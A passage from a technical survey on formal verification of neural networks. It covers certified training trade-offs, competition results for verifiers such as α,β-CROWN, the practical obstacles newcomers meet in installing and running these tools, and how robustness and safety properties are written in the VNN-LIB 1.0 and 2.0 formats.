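where w is a number between 0 and 1. A larger w generally makes more properties provable and lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

The six classifiers that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition show the size of this trade-off. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. Standard accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proves that no change within the radius ε can alter the network's answer. A radius of 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%. The timeouts are out of 10,000 pictures per network.

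| Pictures and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

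Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% of the CIFAR-10 pictures right. At a radius of 8/255, the certified networks classify about 57% correctly, and only about 35% are both correct and backed by a proof. Better verifiers would hardly close that gap. The normal-width network classified about 22 in every 100 pictures correctly without a proof, and timeouts can explain only one or two of those, so there must have been a counterexample for the other 20 or so. The verifier matters more at 2/255, where the wide network's certified accuracy would rise from 60% to almost 75% if every timeout were settled in the network's favour.

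Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out after 1,000 seconds each, using about 832 hours without reaching a verdict. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports similarly long running times in a wider comparison. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, verification took 1,311 hours for the networks trained with MTL-IBP and 1,585 hours for those trained with SABR, a rival method. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per picture reduced the totals to 208 and 227 hours and did not change the comparison between methods. Much of the time therefore goes to a small number of hard cases that a team could choose to leave undecided.

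Someone also has to find good settings for the training. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search that tried 300 combinations for each method on each benchmark, because the settings affect one another in complicated ways. They also found that published results in this field tend to be too optimistic, because researchers commonly choose settings using the test pictures, which are meant for checking how the network handles pictures not used in its design. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using separate pictures instead, the results were always worse, so a team that follows good practice should expect worse results than the published ones.

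Progress has varied with the perturbation radius. In *CTBENCH* (2024), a method called TAPS reached 49.82% standard and 34.89% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. Kaulen's normal network has about 7 percentage points more standard accuracy, but its certified accuracy is less than one point higher. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled, with only marginal gains since researchers first trained networks with interval bounds. They found greater improvement at smaller radii, where the loss of accuracy is also easier to accept.

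Whether a team would accept the loss of accuracy depends on what the model does. One practitioner Mink and colleagues interviewed said that a bank would not want a less accurate model because it would lose money. Another thought that customers would accept lower accuracy if the project would otherwise collapse.

### Where a proof is worth its cost

Proofs are easier to justify for a small network in a safety-critical system. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. The engineers could state ten properties that the advice to the pilot should satisfy, and a failure could cause a collision. Checking all the instances takes at most six hours of computing, and the networks needed no certified training, so the proofs did not reduce accuracy.

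A proof about a small network can also cover far more than the neighbourhood of one picture. One of the competition's benchmarks contains nine control tasks, each with two to six state variables. The verifier has to show that a safety certificate, itself a neural network, is valid in every state within the stated bounds. The certificate is valid if every state it marks as safe meets the safety constraints and a system that starts in one of those states stays among them. Testing can only sample such states, so the chance that it would miss a failure is harder to dismiss.

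Some of these conditions hold outside traditional engineering. Grosse and colleagues found in 2023 that datasets in practice often have fewer features, or input values, than those in security research. Verifiers work best on networks with few inputs, so size alone does not prevent many ordinary teams from using them. A team that uses a language model can also screen messages with a small classifier before they reach the model, and the text benchmark's designers suggest verifying such filters.

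The cost of failure can also change while the network stays the same. If a regulator or customer requires evidence of safety, a team without it may be unable to sell its product, and L should include that loss.

### No reason, or no means

An easier verifier would help only some of the teams that do without proofs. A team that forecasts sales from its own records has no good reason to ask for a proof if outsiders can't access the model and a single error would do little harm. It would be right to ignore even a free, fast verifier if writing out the properties to check took a week.

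Other teams have a reason to ask for proofs but do not know it. One participant in Mink and colleagues' study worked for a company that let outsiders send inputs to its models over the internet, but believed that an evasion attack would require access to the company's internal systems. An attacker could have used the public connection. Such mistakes make it risky to assume that teams that do not ask for proofs do not need them. In the 2022 survey, only 28.7% of participants said that they knew about adversarial machine learning, and those who did tended to be more concerned about attacks. Learning about the subject may have made them more concerned, or people who were already concerned may have sought out the information. When Mink and colleagues explained the attacks, several participants wanted to learn more, but others still considered security a separate field.

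A third set of teams see the need but cannot act on it. In Mink and colleagues' study, the participant who worked on military projects called attacks a constant concern, but said adequate protection would take three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Another participant said projects had so little time that nobody had the energy to develop defences. A third participant had tried to reproduce results from research papers and found it "never straightforward". A tested tool inside PyTorch or a cloud platform could be enough to let people like these act.

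Nobody has measured how many teams fall into each group. The best available sign of serious demand is that six of 28 organisations were ready to assign staff in 2020, but the sample had an unusual number of security-conscious members. They were also considering all kinds of attack, and evasion was near the bottom of the list. The share of all machine-learning teams that would pay for a robustness proof today is probably smaller than six in 28, though it is likely much higher among teams that build controllers, medical devices or aircraft systems.

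## What happens when a newcomer tries to run a verifier?

A team that wants a proof may still fail to get one. For example, a practitioner who has never used a verifier might train a PyTorch classifier to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, then want to check its local robustness on 100 test pictures. The network has a common design, with convolutional layers that slide small filters across the picture, followed by ReLUs and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch.

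The best evidence comes from researchers who ran verifiers as a newcomer might. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, keeping the default settings because they expected practitioners to do the same. They are specialists, so a real newcomer would probably have more trouble. But they submitted the paper in January 2023, and developers may since have fixed some of the faults they encountered.

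### Installation, licences and hardware

Installing a verifier usually means installing other software too. *NNV* (2020), which describes the first version of the NNV tool, lists four packages the tool relied on, including one for geometry and one for converting networks from other formats. Many verifiers also call a solver, a separate program that finds the best values for a set of variables under given constraints. The usual solver is Gurobi, which is commercial. A verifier can encode a small network for Gurobi as a mixed integer program, in which each ReLU has a yes-or-no variable that records whether it is on.

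König and colleagues thank three people in their acknowledgements for helping to install and run the verifiers on their computing cluster. A cluster is harder to set up than a single machine, but few newcomers could get that much help.

The competition's rules make installation somewhat easier. Each team has to supply a script that automatically installs its tool and any licences it needs. These scripts are written for the organisers' cloud machines, so they may need changes to run elsewhere. Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV in a container, which packages a program with the software it depends on. A container saves much of the installation work but doesn't remove the need for a licence.

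Finding out which licences a tool needs can be confusing, because Ladner and colleagues list them both in an overview table and in each team's description of its own tool, and the two do not always match. The tools appear here in order of their 2026 ranking.

| Tool | Licence, overview table | Licence, team's description | Hardware, team's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Gurobi | Gurobi, for certain benchmarks | CPU and GPU |
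| Vibecheck | None | Gurobi | GPU |
| PyRAT | Closed-source licence from CEA | The same, free for academic research | CPU and GPU |
| NeuralSAT | Gurobi | Gurobi | GPU |
| NNV | MATLAB | MATLAB | CPU and GPU |
| CORA | MATLAB | MATLAB | GPU |
| Bright | None | Gurobi | CPU and GPU |
| n2v | None | None | CPU and GPU |
| SuperSimple | None | None | CPU or GPU |
| ACT | Gurobi (optional) | Gurobi (optional) | CPU and GPU |
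| nnenum | None | Gurobi (optional) | CPU |
| SobolBox | None | None | CPU |
| Agate | None | None mentioned | CPU and GPU |

By the stricter of the two accounts, each of the top seven tools needs a commercial or closed licence for at least some uses. The best tool without one is n2v, which came eighth and solved about half as many instances as the winner. The practitioner may still be able to run α,β-CROWN without Gurobi. The α,β-CROWN developers say they use mixed integer programming for smaller networks, so a larger image classifier may never call Gurobi.

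PyRAT's free licence covers academic research, so a company would have to make its own arrangement with CEA. NNV and CORA require MATLAB. According to *NNV*, the tool's developers chose MATLAB partly because engineers who design software-controlled machines already use it. But a team that works in Python would need a new licence and a second programming language.

When teams list "CPU and GPU", it is unclear whether their tool runs acceptably without a graphics processor (GPU). NNV uses one only for its statistical method and does everything else on an ordinary processor (CPU). Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and CORA list only a GPU. The competition's 24 GB card is a reasonable guide to what a user needs, but research papers sometimes use far more. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, using 96 CPU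 cores, an NVIDIA A100 (a data-centre GPU) and up to 128 GB of memory for each benchmark. The tool may not have needed all of that, but a newcomer with a desktop machine is unlikely to match published running times.

### Getting the network into the verifier

The practitioner now exports the model from PyTorch to an ONNX file, which lists the network's operations and weights. König and colleagues found that many verifiers accepted only a limited set of the 79 networks in their study, although all the networks were in ONNX format and every verifier was supposed to support it.

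Some failures came from the format of the input rather than the difficulty of the proof. The verifier Neurify requires images as arrays with two or four dimensions, but most of the handwritten-digit networks it failed on expected three. A practitioner might be able to fix this by exporting the model again with an extra dimension of size one, which would not change any prediction, but they would first have to work out that the array's shape was the problem.

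The verifiers had more trouble with the CIFAR-10 networks, which classify colour photographs. The five that ran on CPUs mostly returned errors about the network's structure, or errors with no stated cause. König and colleagues had run these five through DNNV, a program that translates an ONNX network and a property into the format each verifier expects. They acknowledge that running the tools directly might have avoided some errors, but they chose DNNV because it supported the widest range of networks. DNNV did not support the three GPU verifiers, so they had to run those through three separate programs.

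All eight verifiers accept ReLU, but only four accept max pooling. The study included one CIFAR-10 classifier with max pooling, the closest match to the practitioner's network. Of the four tools, MN-BaB solved 64 of this classifier's 100 instances and the rest solved none. The other two GPU tools failed because of a part of the network's structure other than max pooling. A tool can also fail on functions it lists as supported. MN-BaB lists tanh, a smooth alternative to ReLU, but returned errors on the tanh networks and solved none of their 1,200 instances.

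Support has improved since then. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN handles convolutional, pooling and recurrent layers, and transformers. Other tools support fewer of these. In 2026, all thirteen tools solved some of the ACAS Xu instances, whose networks contain only fully connected layers and ReLUs. Nine solved some instances for residual networks, in which shortcuts carry values past several layers. Six solved some for the vision transformers, five for the object detector and four for VGG-16, which uses max pooling. The tools that solved none in a category may have lacked support for a layer or run out of time.

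Even α,β-CROWN can only verify functions built entirely from operations it supports, as Li and colleagues explain. If the practitioner's code also resizes or normalises each picture before passing it to the network, those steps must also use only supported operations, or be left out of the proof.

One way around an unsupported layer is to change the network, as proposers of competition benchmarks sometimes do. One benchmark's networks naturally compute several paths side by side, but many verifiers accept only a single chain of layers. Its proposer combined the paths into one chain, setting most of the weights to zero, without changing the function the network computes. In the Lyapunov benchmark, the proposers trained a small ReLU network to imitate a drone's motion so that verifiers would not have to handle trigonometric functions. A proof then applies to the imitation, and would need a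 further argument to cover the drone's actual equations.

The practitioner could replace max pooling with average pooling, which is easier for a verifier because it is linear. However, the team would then have to retrain the model and check the new classifier's accuracy. ACT and n2v work directly with PyTorch, which should let some users skip the export, but the tools still have to support every layer in the model.

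### Choosing a verifier

Writing the property has its own difficulties, but the practitioner first has to choose a tool. König and colleagues found that no verifier was best in every case. They tested each of the 79 classifiers on 100 pictures, letting every pixel change by up to 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a limit of one hour per picture. The experiments used about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. The table gives the results for the ReLU networks without max pooling. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits.

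| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST instances solved (of 2,500) | CIFAR-10 instances solved (of 2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |

The tool in the first row is an earlier version of α,β-CROWN, and *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) reports the same results under that name. Of the instances that at least one GPU verifier solved, it solved 97% for MNIST but only 77% for CIFAR-10. BaDNB solved 51% for MNIST and 99% for CIFAR-10, and it was the only GPU tool that gave an answer for 250 of the CIFAR-10 instances. A practitioner working with colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10 who picked α,β-CROWN for its competition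 record would therefore have made the wrong choice, and could not easily have known it beforehand.

These gaps do not mean that one method of proof is that much better than another, because the best tool for a network in this study was often the one that could read it. BaDNB, for example, did badly on MNIST largely because of network structures it did not support and unexplained technical errors.

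Running two verifiers instead of one helps a little. König and colleagues calculated that Neurify and VeriNet, with half an hour each per CIFAR-10 picture, would together solve 963 instances, compared with 915 for Neurify alone in a full hour. On MNIST, nnenum and VeriNet together would solve 1,817, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone. Gains this small hardly justify installing and learning a second tool, unless the first one cannot run on the network.

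The choice looks simpler in 2026. α,β-CROWN came first or joint first on 21 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, and of the eight verifiers in the older study, only nnenum also entered. But the competition results may overstate α,β-CROWN's advantage for a newcomer, because teams choose settings to suit the benchmarks. When König and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 competition, they found that α,β-CROWN dominated the other GPU tools there too, which it had not done in their own results. They think the difference is most likely because the competition used only 17 networks for this kind of property, while they used 79. α,β-CROWN is still a sensible first choice, but its competition score doesn't guarantee that the default settings will suit a particular network.

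### Settings and waiting

According to König, most verifiers have dozens of settings, and some also call a solver with many of its own. Many of these settings control the search for a proof. α,β-CROWN's developers describe combining several techniques, such as adjusting the bounds of all layers together, adding extra constraints called cutting planes, and splitting on different kinds of nonlinear function. Someone who has never studied verification has little basis for deciding which of these would help.

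Other settings depend on the machine. Li and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems in one batch on a GPU. A run can fail if the batch is too large for the GPU's memory. When Agate's developer prepared it for the competition, he made only one adjustment for particular benchmarks, reducing the batch size for large models.

The default settings may be good enough for a first attempt, and the practitioner may not have to wait long. König and colleagues found that renting a GPU machine cost about 47 times as much as renting a CPU machine ($2.176 an hour against $0.0464). To compare tools at equal cost, they cut the time limit for the GPU verifiers from an hour to about 77 seconds. α,β-CROWN still solved 2,245 of the MNIST instances, only two fewer than with the full hour. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB fell from 2,332 to 2,217, still far more than any CPU tool solved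 in an hour.

A practitioner could therefore start with a limit of a minute or two per picture. With a 77-second limit, 100 pictures would take at most about two hours, compared with up to about four days with a one-hour limit. In the 2026 competition, startup added 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 10.9 seconds for ACT, the slowest tool to start. If the practitioner restarts α,β-CROWN for every picture, startup alone will take more than nine minutes for 100 pictures.

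A CPU is sometimes the better choice. On MNIST networks with tanh activations, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 instances on a CPU, while α,β-CROWN solved 319 on a GPU. The practitioner's network uses ReLU, so this exception would not apply.

### Reading the result

When a verifier reaches a definite answer for a colour-image classifier, that answer is most likely a counterexample. Together, the GPU verifiers solved 2,364 of the CIFAR-10 instances for ReLU networks, and 2,262 of these were counterexamples. On MNIST, by contrast, 2,180 of the 2,308 solved instances were proofs. The practitioner may therefore learn only that a small change can make the classifier mislabel almost every picture, which an ordinary adversarial attack would probably have shown with much less work. König notes that some verifiers do not return the counterexample by default, so the user may have to request it.

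If the verifier gives no definite answer, the practitioner has to work out why. It may have run out of time or memory, its bounds may have been too loose, or it may have been unable to process the network. A longer time limit helps only if it ran out of time. SobolBox, for example, returns "unknown" however long it runs when the effective number of inputs (roughly, those that can vary) is above 21,201, because its sampling method cannot handle more. The practitioner's small photographs, with 3,072 input values, are within this limit, but a property that lets every input of VGG-16 vary is far above it.

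Fixing one cause of failure can also expose another. In the study by König and colleagues, nnenum mostly failed on MNIST because it reached the 3 GB memory limit. When they gave it more memory, it solved few additional instances and timed out on many of the rest. They also recorded many errors that were neither memory failures nor timeouts. Most of these had no defined cause and were hard to resolve without detailed knowledge of the verifier. A newcomer who meets one may have to read the tool's source code, ask its developers or give up.

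### What the simplest tool leaves out

SuperSimple avoids many of these difficulties. It needs no licence, and in the competition it ran on a machine without a GPU. It runs only the first two stages of the usual process. It first searches for a counterexample, then propagates bounds using CROWN and a refined version of that method.

SuperSimple solved about half as many instances as the winner, α,β-CROWN. It found 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. Of the 1,613 additional instances that α,β-CROWN solved, 1,438 were proofs.

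SuperSimple is enough for some kinds of network. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 properties and the winner proved 121. On ACAS Xu, it proved 54 and the winner proved 139. It proved none on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, where α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139 respectively. SuperSimple's zeros are partly due to the design of those two benchmarks, because the proposers had removed the images that CROWN could verify on its own.

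The missing proofs mostly require branch and bound, which SuperSimple leaves out. The stronger verifiers already include it, so a user does not have to write it but may have to tune it. NeuralSAT gives some idea of how much tuning matters, because its developers say it works "out of the box" and do not tune it for the competition. It solved 2,637 instances and produced three times as many proofs as SuperSimple. That closes about two-thirds of the gap between SuperSimple and the winner.

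This comparison is rough, because NeuralSAT differs from α,β-CROWN in more than its settings. NeuralSAT also received penalties on 94 instances, so its verdicts should be treated with caution. Still, the comparison suggests that most of the missing half depends on expertise that developers have already built into their programs. The user still needs a GPU and a Gurobi licence, and has to get the verifier to accept the network. Expert tuning would matter most for the remaining third of the gap, about 530 instances.

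### Attempts to lower the barrier

NNV's developers have rebuilt it in Python as n2v, which works with PyTorch and uses the free solver HiGHS, so it needs neither MATLAB nor Gurobi. They say they want to lower the barrier to adoption for people who work in deep learning.

n2v, the easier tool, has so far proved less than NNV. In 2026, its first year in the competition, n2v proved 632 properties to NNV's 1,028, though it found more counterexamples (1,045 to 963). The gap in proofs is widest on networks like the practitioner's. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV proved 93 properties and n2v proved none. But n2v proved 20 properties of the vision transformers, on which NNV solved nothing. A PyTorch user could reasonably start with n2v to see whether verification is useful, and move to a stronger tool if n2v returns "unknown" too often.

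Automated configuration chooses a verifier's settings by trying many combinations on example problems and keeping those that work well. In 2022, König, van Rijn and Hoos used it to assemble a set of solver configurations for two verifiers based on mixed integer programming. These configurations reduced CPU time by average factors of up to 4.7 for MIPVerify and 10.3 for Venus. Kaulen and Hoos have since applied automated configuration to α,β-CROWN, in a 2026 paper that Ladner and colleagues cite.

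The user no longer has to understand each setting, but the search takes extra computing time and needs a collection of suitable problems. The search would suit a company that verifies new versions of a model every week better than someone checking 100 pictures once. It also does not help if the verifier cannot read the network.

The evidence for these improvements comes from their developers or from other specialists. NeuralSAT's developers support their claim with the competition's benchmarks, whose proposers supply networks in ONNX format and properties already written out. One of NeuralSAT's developers helped propose one of these benchmarks. The work on automated configuration measured CPU time, and the competition scores for n2v and SuperSimple count solved instances. None of this evidence shows how long a newcomer takes to get a first verdict, or how many give up before then.

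The competition's organisers are the closest to outside users, since they install and run every tool from its developers' scripts. But several of them develop verifiers, and they can send a failed run back to the developers to fix. A more informative test would be to give a group of PyTorch users a classifier, a verifier and a working day, and record where each of them stopped. This would take far less computing than the 16 years of CPU time that König and colleagues used to compare the tools.

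## How does a practitioner tell a verifier what to prove?

A practitioner who starts from a requirement such as "the car must stay on the road" has to turn it into limits on the network's numerical inputs and outputs, then write those limits in a format the verifier can read. This is some of the hardest work, and competition benchmarks don't show it because their specifications are already written.

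### Where specifications come from

The engineers who wrote the ACAS Xu properties had also designed the collision-avoidance software, so they knew which advice would be dangerous in which situation. Four of their ten properties apply to all 45 networks, and each of the other six applies to only one.

Even here, someone had to settle details such as which range of angles counts as "directly ahead." As Ladner and colleagues explain, the lowest of the five scores decides the advice, whereas most classifiers choose the highest. The requirement not to advise "clear of conflict" therefore means that the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest. Anyone who assumed the usual convention would write a valid query about the wrong property, and the verifier would return a result without any warning.

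An existing product can also supply a specification. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, describe a network that imitates a production cruise-control system. It takes the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and returns an acceleration. The production system keeps the acceleration within fixed limits, so the network should too:

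if 0 ≤ speed ≤ 50, −50 ≤ relative speed ≤ 50 and 0 ≤ distance ≤ 150, then −3 ≤ acceleration ≤ 1.

These limits come from the paper's formula, but the sentence explaining the formula gives −1 to 3. A verifier would check whichever pair it received. Only a reader who knows how the car should behave can catch this kind of error.

Nobody can write a comparable statement for an image classifier. Bollig points out the difficulty of defining a dog, and there is also no mathematical definition of a realistic picture. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "data manifold" for the inputs a network will receive in use, which are usually a small part of all possible inputs. Most random arrangements of pixels look like static, and there is no reason to require a particular answer for them.

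Users therefore fall back on local robustness, which uses small regions around known pictures to approximate the set of realistic ones. These regions exclude pictures of dogs that do not closely resemble any in the dataset.

Some researchers have tried to specify more realistic inputs by placing a generative network in front of the network being verified. In one competition benchmark, the generator takes a picture of a digit and a few numbers describing a distortion, and returns the distorted picture. The verifier checks that the classifier correctly classifies every picture the generator can produce for a range of those numbers. In another benchmark, the generator produces camera images of a vehicle from five numbers, including the vehicle's distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the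 generator. These specifications describe more natural changes than small shifts in every pixel, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce, and a practitioner would first have to train a good generator.

Many requirements are not statements about every input. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) developed a network for Airbus Helicopters, whose aircraft have no on-board weight sensor, that estimates take-off weight from 14 flight parameters, each sampled 25 times. No obvious formula connects these readings to the weight, so the engineers could not state what the output should be for a given input. They instead required the average error to stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. A verifier cannot help with this requirement because it concerns an average over test data. The engineers measured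 an average error of 1.9% on 2,110 test samples.

Even these avionics engineers could state their main requirement only as an average, but they wrote two others that covered every input. The first was that the smallest possible change to the inputs must move the normalised output by less than 0.001, which they checked statistically on samples. The second was that values inside the network must stay within the ranges the aircraft's software can hold. They proved this with interval bounds from auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, after replacing a function whose output had no upper limit with one whose output stays between 0 and 1.

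### From metres to network inputs

A requirement about the world is rarely in the same units as a condition on a network's inputs. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical method for connecting the two. They illustrate it with a self-driving car on a straight road 6 metres wide.

A crosswind pushes the car sideways, and the wind's strength can change by at most 1 unit per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of up to 0.25 metres. At each step, a small network takes the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns c, a change in sideways velocity. The requirement is that the car never leaves the road.

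To use a verifier, someone first has to work out what this demands of the network. If the car kept drifting as it did between the last two readings, the next reading would be about x + (x − y), or 2x − y. The network's correction has to bring that value close to the centre:

|c + 2x − y| < 1.25, whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25.

The figure of 1.25 follows from the other numbers. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre. A change in the wind can move the car by 1 metre, and the sensor errors can distort 2x − y by up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 metres. That leaves 3 − 1 − 0.75 = 1.25. Daggitt and colleagues used the proof assistant Agda to prove that any controller meeting this condition keeps the car on the road.

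But the network does not take metres. Networks train better on inputs of similar size, so the code around this one converts each reading from the range −4 to 4 into a number from 0 to 1:

x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (y + 4)/8.

The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substituting x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4 into the condition shows that a counterexample must satisfy one of these:

16x₀ − 8x₁ + c ≤ 2.75, or

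16x₀ − 8x₁ + c ≥ 5.25.

The verifier receives these inequalities, and an engineer would struggle to see that they describe a road. They can also easily stop matching the code. If a colleague retrained the network with readings scaled from −5 to 5, the old limit of 0.90625 would represent about 4.06 metres instead of 3.25, and both inequalities would be wrong too, but the verifier would still return a result.

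The whole argument needs a proof about the car, a proof about the network and a proof that the conversion between them is right. Proof assistants suit the first and network verifiers suit the second, but neither suits the third. Network verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary code that prepares the data, and users of a proof assistant would have to write out a condition that may involve tens of thousands of inputs.

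Business data brings a related problem when, for example, a loan model takes a yes-or-no answer as 0 or 1. A query can require the input to be exactly 0 or 1, but each such requirement splits the problem into more cases, and the computing time grows quickly. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the most common solution is to allow every value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample with an input of 0.97, and the practitioner has to recognise that this could never happen.

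### A small query

The cruise-control property shows what the finished text looks like. In VNN-LIB 1.0, the conditions are:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 50.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -50.0))
(assert (<= X_1 50.0))
(assert (>= X_2 0.0))
(assert (<= X_2 150.0))
(assert (or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))
```

X_0, X_1 and X_2 are the three inputs in order, and Y_0 is the output. The operator comes before the values it compares, so the first line means that X_0 is at least 0. The network is in a separate ONNX file.

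The last line describes a failure, which is an acceleration below −3 or above 1. The verifier looks for an input that makes every line true, so the user has to write the opposite of what they want. It is easy to make a mistake here. If the user typed "and" instead of "or", the line would require a number both below −3 and above 1. No such number exists, so the verifier would correctly report no counterexample for any network. The user would take this as a proof.

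The same query in VNN-LIB 2.0 begins by declaring the network:

```
(declare-network cruise
  (declare-input X float32 [1,3])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 50.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -50.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 50.0))
(assert (>= X[0,2] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0,2] 150.0))
(assert (or (< Y[0,0] -3.0) (> Y[0,0] 1.0)))
```

A complete file also has a line at the top with the version number. The declaration describes the input as one row of three numbers, stored in the common 32-bit format, and the output as a single number. The user chooses the names. Under Demarchi and colleagues' rules for the older version, variable names had to match those in the ONNX file. The new version matches inputs and outputs by their order, so a team can export the model again under different internal names without rewriting the query. The user still has to describe the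 failure, so the "and" mistake is just as possible.

### What version 2.0 repairs

The two queries look similar because most of the changes are in the rules behind them. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains what was wrong with the old rules, starting with the lack of a formal syntax. No document defined exactly which texts were valid queries, so each verifier's developers wrote their own program to read them, and the tools came to accept incompatible variants.

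The numbering of pixels shows how this can happen. The 2023 description allowed two notations for a value in a grid. If rows and columns are counted from zero, the pixel in row 2 and column 3 of a 28-by-28 picture could be written as X_2-3 or as X followed by a single number. Demarchi and colleagues describe the single numbers as running row by row, which makes this pixel number 2 × 28 + 3 = 59. But the formula they print runs down the columns and gives 2 + 28 × 3 = 86. A tool that followed the formula would apply one pixel's limits to another. Researchers also disagree about what the old version could express. Ladner and colleagues say it lacked linear arithmetic, while Roy and colleagues say it had the same arithmetic as the new one.

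Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a single notation, in which the pixel is X[2,3]. A program can check a query against the declared shape and reject a reference to a pixel that does not exist.

The old version also assumed one network with one input and one output, but some useful properties compare two runs. For example, to show that a credit score never falls when income rises, a verifier has to consider the same network at two different incomes. Users of the old format worked around this by merging two copies of the network into one large ONNX model before verification. Roy and colleagues object that nobody deploys the merged model, and that merging prevents a verifier from reusing the bounds it calculated for one copy on the other.

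In the new version, a user can declare several networks in a query and specify that two of them are the same, or that they have the same structure but different weights. The second option would suit a team that wants to check whether a retrained or compressed model's outputs still match those of the old one. A query can also refer to several inputs, such as a picture and a list of facts about it, or to values inside the network.

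This should make some workarounds unnecessary. In a benchmark on steering aircraft along a taxiway, the limits on the output depend on the input, which the old format could not express. The proposers added a connection that copied the inputs into the output so that the query could refer to both. In version 2.0 they could write the condition directly. Other workarounds will remain. The designers of the power-grid benchmark built the laws of alternating current into their network because VNN-LIB had no sines or cosines, and arithmetic in the new version is still limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication.

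Users of version 1.0 could not specify the type of numbers in a query. A deployed network rounds its results to a limited number of digits, but many verifiers treat every number as exact, which can make their verdicts wrong. In version 2.0, every input and output has a declared type. A user who writes "real" instead of a type such as "float32" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding.

The old format also had no formal semantics, an exact rule for turning a query into a mathematical question. The new format defines a query as the question of whether any inputs make all its assertions true for the given networks. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole definition in Agda, which checks that its parts are consistent with each other. Practitioners won't read it, but developers can use it to prove that a program correctly translates users' requirements into queries.

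Long specifications, a complaint about version 1.0, are still a problem in version 2.0. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that local robustness takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for a small picture, because every pixel needs its own limits. Version 2.0 can declare all the pixels in one line, but each comparison still involves single numbers, so a 28-by-28 picture needs 2 × 784 = 1,568 comparisons for the input alone. Writing these by hand is impractical, so the practitioner needs a script or a more convenient language to generate them.

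### The dependence on ONNX

A query also depends on what the ONNX file means, and the ONNX standard changes from release to release. To avoid publishing a new VNN-LIB each time, Roy and colleagues left gaps in the VNN-LIB standard for everything that belongs to the model format, and called the information that fills those gaps a network theory. A network theory must supply the number types, a way to represent arrays and models, a way to refer to values inside a model and, above all, the mathematical function that each model computes. If a later ONNX release adds a number type, only the network theory changes. Existing queries don't have to change, because the verifier finds the ONNX version in the model file. A network theory could also describe PyTorch's own file format.

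ONNX has no complete network theory yet because it has no formal semantics. When Cordeiro and colleagues checked its documentation in 2024, they found convolution explained only as an operation that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Entries for other operations referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. VNN-LIB 2.0 therefore defines exactly how a query's meaning depends on the network's meaning, but the network's meaning is still defined partly informally.

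Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish four levels of detail for defining a model. The simplest is the mathematical formula. The second fixes the number format and what happens when a result is too large for it, the third fixes the order of every addition and multiplication, and the fourth assigns each operation to a piece of hardware. Each added level removes another reason the model on the aircraft might give slightly different answers from the model its developers tested.

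In 2024, a working group formed to write the ONNX Safety-Related Profile, a precisely defined subset of ONNX for safety-related systems. The group had not announced a release date by the time Roy and colleagues published their paper in 2026.

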